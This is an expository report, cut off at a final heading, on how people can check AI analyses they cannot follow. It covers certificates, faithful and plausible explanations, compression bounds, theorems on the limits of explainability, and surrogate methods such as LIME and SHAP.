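# Verifying AI analyses that people cannot follow: interpretable models, compression and proof

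## What it means to verify an analysis without following it

AI systems now prove theorems, diagnose patients and score loan applications, and the computation behind one result can run to millions of steps. An analysis, in this report, is a conclusion from such a system together with the reasoning or computation that led to it. Following an analysis means understanding each step and why it leads to the next. Verifying it means gaining good grounds for believing the conclusion, with or without following the steps. Someone who reads a textbook proof usually does both at once. When an analysis is very long, people may only be able to verify it, and researchers in several fields have looked for ways to turn such an analysis into something a person can check.

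A person can verify an answer without following how it was found. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8051. They could divide by the primes in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first twenty-two primes all leave a remainder, and then 83 goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. The check is the same whether the person did all the divisions, noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7² and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or got the pair from a machine they knew nothing about. The difference in effort between finding and checking the factors grows with the size of the number. For a 600-digit number with two prime factors of similar length, trial division would take far longer than the universe has existed, but a computer could still do the multiplication in an instant.

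Computer scientists call a pair like 83 and 97 a certificate, an object that a simple procedure can check regardless of where it came from. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs for complex tasks should supply one with every output. Their first example uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The task is to decide whether each point can be coloured red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also outputs the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Such a loop proves that no such colouring exists, because colours would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of lines.

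The user needs to understand why an odd loop means the graph can't be coloured with two colours, and McConnell and colleagues insist on this. She doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why every graph that can't be coloured this way contains one. Someone who verifies an analysis without following it therefore still has to follow the link between the certificate and the conclusion, but that is much less to follow than the analysis itself.

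Some answers don't come with a certificate that is easy to check. The number 8053 is prime, so it has no pair of smaller factors to multiply as a check, and without a cleverer certificate the checker has to redo the divisions. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out a similar asymmetry in mazes. Tracing a highlighted path to the exit proves that a way out exists, but finding that the path runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Open-ended writing and ambiguous advice are harder still to verify, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that they have no easy objective check.

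People without a certificate usually rely on a track record. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks. This gives him some reason for confidence, but the benchmarks measure average accuracy, so he can't tell from the score whether his answer is among the one in ten that are wrong.

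### Explaining a system and checking one analysis

Bob's difficulty is an example of a more general confusion between explaining a system and checking an analysis. Explaining a system means accounting for its behaviour on many inputs, while checking an analysis means finding out whether one conclusion is true.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a program that computes each score through millions of multiplications and additions, using numerical weights acquired in training. An auditor wants to know how the network treats applicants in general, while a loan officer wants to know whether one refused applicant would have repaid. A perfect explanation of the network may answer the auditor's question without helping the loan officer. If the network refuses people for bad reasons, the explanation describes those reasons exactly, but an applicant refused for a bad reason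 might have defaulted anyway. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that describing accurately how a model decides differs from giving correct arguments for the task, and that the correct arguments do not depend on any model.

Being able to check an analysis does not mean being able to explain it either. Someone who has verified that 83 × 97 = 8051 does not know from that what the same program will do with the next number. McConnell and colleagues count this as the strength of the method, because checking whether one output is right is easier than checking whether the program was implemented correctly. The two tasks overlap at one extreme, since proving a program correct on every possible input would also check all its outputs in advance. But strictly speaking, such a proof has to cover the processor, the operating system and the compiler as well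 as the program, and it needs an exact definition of "correct", which nobody has for a good loan decision.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person deciding a single case only to the extent that it lets that person verify the recommendation, and that whether it reflects the AI's own reasoning is "largely irrelevant". The path through the maze works as an explanation even if the AI found it by a method that nobody understands. The usual explanation of a loan or bail decision, a list of the factors that weighed most, describes the process but leaves the answer as uncertain as before. This seems right for the loan officer. The auditor's work still has a purpose, because the bank will also run the network on next year's applicants, and nobody can check those analyses yet. Fok and Weld allow that accounts of the process may help with debugging or with predicting how a system will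 generalise.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is something shorter or simpler that a person can examine in place of a model or an analysis. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it convinces readers, from its faithfulness, which is whether it matches what the model computes.

Suppose the bank's network has two million weights and refuses a loan to a woman whose debts come to 45 percent of her income. A second program, trained on sentences that loan officers wrote, produces the explanation "debts too high for her income". The explanation is plausible, since any loan officer would accept it, but it is unfaithful to how the network decided. When an engineer halves the debt figure and runs the network again, the score hardly changes, and when she changes only the postcode, the network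 approves the loan. The engineer could instead print out the network's arithmetic, with one line for each weight. That printout would be faithful down to the internal steps, but reading it at one line a second would take twenty-three days without a break.

She might also try a rule that refuses anyone from these forty postcodes. Suppose it reproduces 97 percent of the network's decisions. Its outputs are then faithful to that degree, a property that Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity. Its internal steps may still differ from the network's, which could reach the same refusals through a mixture of income, age and address that happens to pick out the same people. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say whether they mean its outputs or its steps.

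Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Detecting the mismatch requires an experiment on the model, like the engineer's changes to the debt figure and the postcode. Even experiments give indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on various stand-in tests, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

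An explanation can help people check a system's answers without explaining the system, so testing whether it improves their decisions doesn't show whether it describes how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to account for its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

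Zhao asks that an explanation of a network's internals be faithful, readable by people, and true beyond the examples that suggested it. These requirements can conflict, because a faithful account of a circuit, the part of a network that carries out some behaviour, can be too large for anyone to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition and will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree than require it in full. Their argument has a gap, because a shorter description can be exact if the original contained repetition.

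### Bits, compression and Kolmogorov complexity

We can measure that loss in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Thirteen bits can distinguish 2¹³ = 8192 possibilities, enough to pick out any whole number from 0 to 8191, including 8051. If each of the two million weights in the bank's network takes 16 bits, the whole network takes 32 million bits.

Compression replaces a description with a shorter one. Lossless compression lets a reader rebuild the original exactly, as "write 01 half a million times" does for a string of a million digits. Lossy compression permanently discards some detail, as most digital photographs do. The postcode rule is a lossy compression of the network. A five-digit postcode takes 17 bits, so forty of them take 680 bits, plus a little more for the wording, while the network's weights take 32 million. Because of the lost detail, the rule makes a wrong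 prediction in 3 percent of cases.

A list of exceptions can restore the detail that the rule loses. If the bank handled 100,000 applications last year, the rule gets 3,000 of them wrong, and identifying one application out of 100,000 takes 17 bits. The rule and its exceptions together take about 52,000 bits. Anyone who has the applications can use the rule and the list to reconstruct all of last year's decisions, with roughly half the bits needed to record the decisions one by one. Most of those bits describe the exceptions, and the rule is short enough for a person to read because it leaves them out.

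The limit of lossless compression is an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The million alternating digits have a very low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it contains no pattern that a program could use to shorten it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every object. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

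Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a description but not the computation needed to use it, so the shortest description of a result may not be the easiest to check. For the 600-digit number discussed earlier, the instruction "divide by each number in turn until one goes in exactly" is very short and, together with the number, determines both factors, but carrying it out would take more than a century. Writing out the factors takes about as many digits as the original number, and anyone with a computer can check them at once.

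### From unread results to checkable objects

People already receive results that no one has read through. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day or so of its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), though nobody yet understood its many steps, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling such results proofs because they hold that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection is that people can't follow the argument, and a mathematician can share it without doubting that the theorem is true. Outside mathematics,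 people who receive an analysis that no one has read seldom have anything as strong as a formal proof to rely on.

There are six main ways to turn a complex analysis into something that can be checked. All of them raise the question of how much an explanation can be compressed before it stops being faithful to the analysis, and there are theorems on this question.

- Researchers can replace a complex model with an interpretable one, such as a short list of rules, that a person can trace from input to output.
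- They can use an explanation of a network's internals to build a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour.
- Where no such proof is feasible, they can count the bits that an explanation takes, add the bits for whatever it leaves unexplained, and compare totals.
- A model can write out its reasoning in ordinary language, in full or in summary, for people to read.
- An AI system can deliver its result as a formal proof, which a small program checks step by step against a specification, the exact statement of what the proof is supposed to establish.
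- A strong system, the prover, can argue for its answer before a weaker verifier that decides whether to accept it, sometimes with a rival system arguing the other side.

Simple models, bit counts and proofs about networks mainly explain a system, while formal proofs and contests between systems check one conclusion. People use written reasoning for both purposes, often without saying which.

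## How short a faithful explanation can be

The theorems on shortening explanations build on rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. The theory gives the smallest number of bits, or rate, that can describe some data within an acceptable amount of error, or distortion.

Suppose an AI system has given 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, each as likely to be yes as no and unrelated to the others. A complete record takes 1,000 bits. A 333-bit record could list the first 333 verdicts and leave the reader to guess the rest. The reader would get about half of the guesses wrong, so the overall error would be about 33 percent.

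A better summary, also 333 bits long, divides the verdicts into groups of three and records the majority answer in each. The reader assumes that all three verdicts match the majority. Two of the eight possible groups are unanimous, and the reader gets those right. The other six each contain one verdict that the reader gets wrong, so the average error is 6/8 × 1/3, or 25 percent. Larger groups reduce the error further. In the general method, writer and reader agree in advance on a long list of possible records, and the summary is the number of the entry closest to the true record. With very long lists, the error falls to about 17 percent at the same rate of one bit for every three verdicts.

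A 500-bit summary of 1,000 verdicts must get at least about 11 percent of them wrong on average, however it is designed. The summary can pick out one of 2⁵⁰⁰ entries in a list, and each entry is within 110 errors of at most about 2⁵⁰⁰ possible records. Together, the entries can cover at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records, which is the total number possible. If noticeably fewer errors were allowed, nearly all records would be too far from every entry. In general, an error rate of D requires 1 − H(D) bits per verdict, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). For D = 0.1, H(D) is 0.469, so 1,000 verdicts need about 531 bits.

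| Share of verdicts the reader may get wrong | Bits needed for 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 |
| 5% | 714 |
| 10% | 531 |
| 11% | 500 |
| 25% | 189 |
| 50% | 0 |

The first few errors save the most. Accepting ten wrong verdicts shortens the summary by 81 bits, or about eight bits per error.

Coin tosses are the hardest case to summarize because they contain no pattern. If the bank's 100,000 loan decisions had been coin tosses, a summary that matched 97 percent of them would have needed about 80,000 bits. The forty-postcode rule matched as many with about 700 bits, given the applications. How much a summary must lose therefore depends on how much pattern the original has, so a formula for coin tosses can't be used to calculate the loss for a real model.

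### What counts as an error

The table also counts every wrong verdict as equally bad. An auditor who only wants to know how many of the 1,000 verdicts were yes can get the exact answer from 10 bits, which are enough to encode any number from 0 to 1,000, but those bits are nearly useless for finding out what verdict number 412 was.

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient for a question if the full data contain nothing more that helps answer it. If someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of independent tosses is irrelevant. But if the coin may have worn down during the tosses, the count is no longer sufficient, because the order matters.

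Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that in rate-distortion theory the user chooses the measure of error, and that this choice determines which features of the data survive compression. In their example, a transcript of speech takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words. But it loses the voice, so it doesn't help identify the speaker.

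Exact sufficient summaries that are also as short as possible are rare, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes, and the information bottleneck is a way to settle for nearly sufficient ones. The user first names a question Y, such as whether an applicant will repay. The method then looks for a summary T of the data X that makes

I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

as small as possible. I(T; X) is the mutual information between summary and data, the number of bits that one provides about the other, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits that the summary provides about the answer. The number β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. At β = 0 every applicant gets the same summary, and as β grows the summary keeps finer and finer detail.

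Suppose there are four equally common groups of loan applicants, who repay 90, 88, 22 and 20 percent of the time. Naming an applicant's group takes two bits and gives 0.37 bits of information about whether she will repay. Merging the first two groups into "good risk" and the last two into "bad risk" shortens the summary to one bit and loses less than a thousandth of a bit of the information about repayment. The method of Tishby and colleagues merges cases that have nearly the same implications for Y, which here is repayment. They didn't have to choose this measure of error themselves, because it follows from the minimisation.

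Someone still has to choose the question beforehand and have data on its answers. If the four groups also live in different districts, the one-bit summary doesn't distinguish all the districts, and an auditor who later suspects discrimination by postcode can't recover the lost information from it. A short explanation can therefore be complete for one question and useless for another, so readers need to know which question it was made to answer.

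### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rate-distortion theory describes the tradeoff between length and error in summaries of data. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) examines the same tradeoff for explanations of models. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Their complexities are measured by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f) and K(g). Rao's explanation error function, ε_f(k), is the smallest error that any explanation with a complexity of at most k bits can achieve. It never rises as k grows, because a higher limit still allows all the simpler explanations. It reaches zero no later than k = K(f), where the model can serve as its own explanation.

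By the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs on at least one input. To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and guarantees very little, since a single disagreement among billions of inputs would satisfy it. Rao also shows that the worst error must be at least the smallest amount by which any output can change. For a yes-or-no model, that means reversing one verdict, but for a model that gives credit scores to six decimal places, it is a negligible millionth of a point on one applicant's score.

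People usually care about the average error over the inputs that actually occur. An explanation simpler than the model can have zero average error, contrary to Rao's claim that it must have some. Consider a model that takes whole numbers up to a million. Below 1,000 it answers whether the number is even, and from 1,000 upwards it looks up the answer in a table filled in by coin tosses. The model's complexity is close to a million bits, nearly all of it in the table. If users enter only numbers below 1,000, the explanation "is it even?" takes a few dozen bits and always agrees with the model, so its average error is zero.

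Rao's proof mishandles inputs that never occur. It replaces f with a function that matches f on the inputs that do occur and does something simple elsewhere. This new function is simple, which the proof treats as a contradiction because f would then have a short description, the simple function plus corrections. But the corrections also take up bits, and in the example they are the table, which has nearly a million entries.

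The example shows that a short explanation can be perfectly accurate in use, even when the model is enormously complex. But if users start entering larger numbers, the explanation will be wrong half the time, and they could not have predicted this from its past accuracy. Anyone who wants an explanation to predict how a model will behave in new circumstances therefore can't rely on its average error in the old ones.

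Rao makes the stronger claim that, for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This can't be right either. A random table with 2²⁰ entries (about 1.05 million) takes one bit per entry. Someone could store the first million entries, guess the other 49,000 or so, and get only about 2 percent of the whole table wrong. The counting argument behind the claim does work for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table, which fits the earlier calculation that an error of 25 percent required 189 bits for 1,000 coin tosses. The corrected result is still a real limit, but it concerns random functions, and people train models because the world has patterns to learn.

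### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many models are smooth, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Rao explains any such function by scaling each of its d inputs to run from 0 to 1, dividing the input space into small cubical cells, and listing one output value for each cell. If L = 1 and the explanation may be off by 0.1, a function of one input needs 5 cells, a function of two inputs needs 64, and a function of ten inputs needs 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. Halving the permitted error with ten inputs multiplies the number of cells by about a thousand.

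These figures are enough for any Lipschitz function, though a particular one may need much less. Rao offers a matching lower bound as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the explanation length it implies grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. With ten inputs and the numbers above, that length is roughly 33 bits. The bound also can't hold for every Lipschitz function, since a model that gives everyone the same score is Lipschitz and has a very short exact explanation.

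A different argument does show that some smooth functions need enormous explanations. Divide the ten-input space into four parts along each side, which makes about a million cells, and give each cell either a small bump 0.125 high or a small dip 0.125 deep. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and because there are about 2 to the power of a million such functions, most need explanations of about a million bits. It is an open question how much real models resemble these functions. Rao observes that real data often occupy only a small part of the input space, and that the exponent then depends on the dimension of that part. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. This reduces the number of cells a great deal, but ten dimensions can still require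 a trillion.

Explaining a model near a single input should be easier than explaining all of it. It can't be harder if explanations are judged by their worst error, because any explanation of the whole model also works in each neighbourhood. Rao argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The proof holds for neighbourhoods with a radius of up to δ/L, where δ is the permitted error and L limits how fast the output can change. Within that radius the output changes by at most δ, so the explanation can just state the output at the centre. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao proposes a program that finds which small region an input is in and returns the output stored for that region. Rao's estimate of the program's length omits the bits needed to store those outputs.

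A short explanation can be faithful without being very informative. For example, "Applicants almost identical to you score about 0.62" is accurate, but it gives the applicant no idea why. An explanation that covers enough cases to be interesting may need to be long.

Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error becomes large for sufficiently complex models, but the theorems don't establish this. However complex the model, they guarantee only the smallest possible change of output on a single input. They do support a narrower conclusion, that a regulation requiring "full explainability" without specifying a tolerable error could be impossible to satisfy. Regulators would do well to specify the inputs too.

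### Suzuki and Wang's four-way conflict

Rao's results have a weakness, because a model's complexity may come from details that hardly affect its performance. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that any bound based on the complexity of the process the AI is supposed to predict has the same weakness. A slight change to the probabilities of two outcomes, one of which is very hard to describe, can make such a process arbitrarily complex, while a simple model still predicts it almost perfectly. They instead examine the complexity of the individual outputs.

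In Suzuki and Wang's setting, an AI receives an input x and assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y, as a language model does with possible replies. The log perplexity of the correct output is −log₂ Q(y|x), measured in bits, and it is higher when the model gives that output a lower probability. A probability of one half gives a log perplexity of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. A model performs well if its average log perplexity is low. A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can calculate all of the model's probabilities for that input, to any desired precision. This definition requires faithfulness only to the model's outputs, but they note that it can include the internal steps if those are counted as part of the output.

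Their inequality, leaving out small logarithmic terms and a constant, is

average log perplexity + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs.

The length is in bits. The conditional complexity on the right is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y from the input x.

The proof turns an explanation into a program of this kind. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible output, each as long as that output's probability. Any number inside an interval identifies its output, and a likely output needs only a few digits because its interval is long. Identifying y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) binary digits. A fixed decoding program can reproduce y from the explanation and these digits, so the total length of all three can't be less than that of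 the shortest program for y.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They assume only that an extremely long text isn't interpretable, without defining interpretability, and support this with figures on reading speed. An adult reads about 238 words of English non-fiction a minute, or about 4 billion bits in a year of nonstop reading. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight, which would take seven years to read. Like the printout of the bank's network, the weights and the code that runs them are completely faithful but far too long to read.

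For a single question, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the model's answer, so it doesn't show that an explanation has to be anywhere near as long as the weights. A program can always print the answer, so the answer's complexity can't be much higher than its length in bits. At Suzuki and Wang's figures of 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, a 500-word answer comes to about 16,000 bits. It takes two minutes to read, and the weights are more than a million times as long.

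In practice the requirement is usually even weaker, because ordinary prose is predictable. Suppose the shortest program for the answer has 3,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,500 bits. The explanation must then be at least about 500 bits long, or one line of text, and the constant omitted from the formula above could easily offset those 500 bits. For a yes-or-no verdict on a loan, the inequality sets no meaningful minimum length.

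Suzuki and Wang recognise part of this problem. If we replace the complexity of the outputs with their entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are on average, the inequality sets no minimum length for explanations, because the log perplexity alone is always at least as large as the entropy. The bound matters only when the outputs are hard to describe but the model still predicts them well. Their example is an environment with one correct output, a long patternless string. A model that has memorised the string has a log perplexity of zero, and any faithful explanation of its behaviour must contain the string in some form.

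General-purpose models memorise a great deal, so this example is less artificial than it looks, and the bound becomes much stronger when applied to many questions together. Suppose a model can give the six-digit catalogue numbers of a million museum objects, almost always correctly, and nobody could work out any of the numbers from the others. Each number holds about 20 bits. If the million questions are treated as one long input, the inequality requires any faithful explanation of the whole model to have roughly 20 million bits, which would take about 43 hours to read. Nearly all of it would be catalogue numbers, which a reader could leave in an appendix while she studied the rest, much as she could read the bank's postcode rule without the list of exceptions.

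Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, or to accept a simpler and weaker model where that is enough. They advise regulators to assume that every explanation is incomplete. This advice is sensible for models that hold millions of unrelated facts. But their theorem covers only complete faithfulness, as they acknowledge, so it does not show how short an explanation could be if it were right 99 percent of the time. They also concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program could write good text, and they base it on the failure of every approach before large language models.

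### Large networks can compute simple functions

In all these theorems, Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function a model computes, however many weights the model has. The bank's network has 32 million bits of weights, but if its decisions followed the postcode rule on every possible application, the function's complexity would be under a thousand bits or so, and the rule would be an exact explanation. The complexity gap theorem would not rule this out, because the size of a network only sets an upper limit on the complexity of the function it computes.

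Most long strings of bits can barely be shortened. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard counting argument, which shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by even ten bits. A network with random weights would probably be just as hard to shorten. Trained networks are different, because a description of the training procedure can also serve as a description of the network. The paper's example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Its network is large, but the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple, so "run this algorithm on these rules" is a short description of the finished network. This description specifies every weight exactly if the random numbers come from a known starting value and the computer does its arithmetic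 the same way each time.

A short description of how AlphaZero was trained can, in principle, specify the network exactly. Nobody would accept this as an explanation of how AlphaZero plays, but it shows that no theorem about description length can rule out a short, exact account of a very large network. A similar description of a language model would be much longer because it would have to include the enormous collection of text the model learned from.

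A short description may also exist that no one can find. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string of bits. The string has low complexity, because the generator and the key are enough to reproduce it. But to an observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the key, it should look exactly like coin tosses, as Finzi and colleagues explain. So failing to find a simple account of a network doesn't show that the network is complex.

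### Short programs that no one can follow

Rao treats the complexity of a function as a measure of "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior". Chess is a good test of this idea. A perfect chess player needs only a few lines of code, plus the rules. A position in which the player to move is checkmated counts as −1, and a drawn position counts as 0. For any other position p,

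value(p) = the largest value of −value(q), over all positions q that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. The program calculates the value of every position it could move to and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Since the rules end very long games as draws, the search is finite, and the program never makes a mistake.

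By Rao's measure, perfect chess is therefore a very simple function, and these few lines explain it with zero error. A person can understand each line in a few minutes. But nobody could follow the calculation that leads to any one move, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and a computer examining a billion a second would need over 10²³ years to visit them all. Someone who has read the whole program knows what perfect play is, but still doesn't know whether White can force a win from the opening position, or why a particular move is best.

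Suzuki and Wang avoid this difficulty by claiming only that an interpretable explanation must be short, not that a short one must be interpretable. They leave limits on computing time to future work, which Finzi and colleagues have begun. Their measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Such an observer may need a longer description than an unlimited one would. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything by applying the rules. Anyone else does better to learn about the shapes that appear on the grid, such as the "gliders" that travel across it, and how they move and collide. A catalogue of these shapes is longer than the rules, just as a chess manual is longer than the search program. The manual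 is sometimes wrong, but a player can use it during a game.

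## Replacing a complex model with a simple one

A chess manual that is sometimes wrong can be more useful than a perfect program nobody can follow. For the same reason, researchers often leave a neural network as it is and fit a second, much simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The forty-postcode rule for the bank's network is a surrogate.

To fit a surrogate, the engineer first collects inputs, such as last year's loan applications, then runs the network on each one and records its decision. She doesn't use data on whether the applicants repaid, because the surrogate has to imitate the network. Next she picks a kind of model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions. A program fits the tree by trying every available question, keeping the one that best separates refusals from approvals, and repeating this within each group until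 it reaches the limit she has set. Finally, she runs both models on applications that weren't used in the fitting and counts how often they agree.

Suppose she sets aside 10,000 applications and allows two questions. The program first chooses to split on whether the applicant's postcode is one of the forty, and then, for everyone else, on whether debts exceed 60 percent of income.

| Group | Applications | Network refuses | Tree's decision | Disagreements |
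|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the forty postcodes | 2,000 | 1,900 | Refuse | 100 |
| Other postcode, debts above 60% of income | 250 | 175 | Refuse | 75 |
| Other postcode, lower debts | 7,750 | 25 | Approve | 25 |

The tree disagrees with the network in 200 cases, so it agrees in 98 percent of them. The postcode rule alone agrees in 97 percent, and a rule that approved everyone would agree in 79 percent. An agreement figure means little without a baseline like this last one. If the network refused only 3 percent of applicants, approving everyone would match it 97 percent of the time without explaining how it decides.

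The tree is also wrong 30 percent of the time in the second group, which can't be seen from the overall figure. A refused applicant in that group learns little from hearing that her debts were too high, since the network approves nearly a third of the people to whom the same reason applies.

### Explaining one decision at a time

One remedy is to fit a separate surrogate around each decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple surrogate g, which adds up a weight for each word present and may use at most K words, say ten. The fit makes

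Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the model's output and g(z) is the surrogate's. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original text grows, so near copies count most. For images, the method greys out patches instead of deleting words. With 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

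Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The program was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of how it classified one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so the program could score well on them while relying on headers.

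This is good evidence that a surrogate can expose a bad system. To spot the fault, a reader needed to know only that header words have nothing to do with religion. Sensible words in the list would have been much weaker evidence that the program worked well, because the list covered only one post and close variations of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's features may be too limited to describe what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain why, because the sepia colour covers the whole image. A linear surrogate also fits badly where the model's output curves sharply, even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model near that case and showing the result to the user.

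The choice of neighbourhood width σ can also change the sign of a feature's weight. Suppose a network's score rises with income overall but dips between 30,000 and 35,000. For an applicant who earns 32,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income a negative weight and a wide one gives it a positive weight. Both weights describe the network correctly at their own scale, but the applicant sees only one.

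Recent work has mostly improved the fit. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) tested a variant of LIME called SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025. SLIME replaces the straight line with a formula that can curve, and fits it to real cases near the one being explained as well as artificial ones. On eight standard datasets, at five points in each, SLIME matched the network's outputs more closely than LIME did. The comparison measured agreement only at or near each chosen point, so it doesn't show whether the formula reflects the network's internal steps or matches its outputs on distant cases.

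### What attribution scores leave open

Many tools report only a score for each input, meant to show how much that input contributed to the output. The most popular is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

Suppose the bank's network gives applicants an average score of 0.50 and gives one woman 0.10. The average score would be 0.40 if only her debts were known, and 0.30 if only her postcode were. If the debts are revealed first, they account for a fall of 0.10 and the postcode for a further 0.30. In the opposite order, each accounts for a fall of 0.20. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −0.15 for the debts and −0.25 for the postcode. These two values add up to the whole difference of −0.40, a property called completeness.

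These numbers don't establish that the woman could raise her score by moving house, though someone who reads them will probably conclude that she could. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a flexible enough class of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when an input changes. Linear means that adding two models together adds their attributions. SHAP is both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to it.

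A network whose only input is income shows why. If its average score is 0.50 and its score for an income of 30,000 is 0.60, completeness forces the attribution for income to be +0.10. The attribution is the same whether the network gives higher or lower scores just above 30,000.

The theorem shows what can happen in the worst case, but not how often it happens in real networks. Suzuki and Wang point out that it applies only to feature attribution, not to explanations in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, as the engineer did earlier when she changed the postcode and ran the network again.

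Users also have to choose among explanation methods that can contradict each other about the same decision. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard. They add that when an explanation looks odd, a person can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

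### Where the disagreements fall

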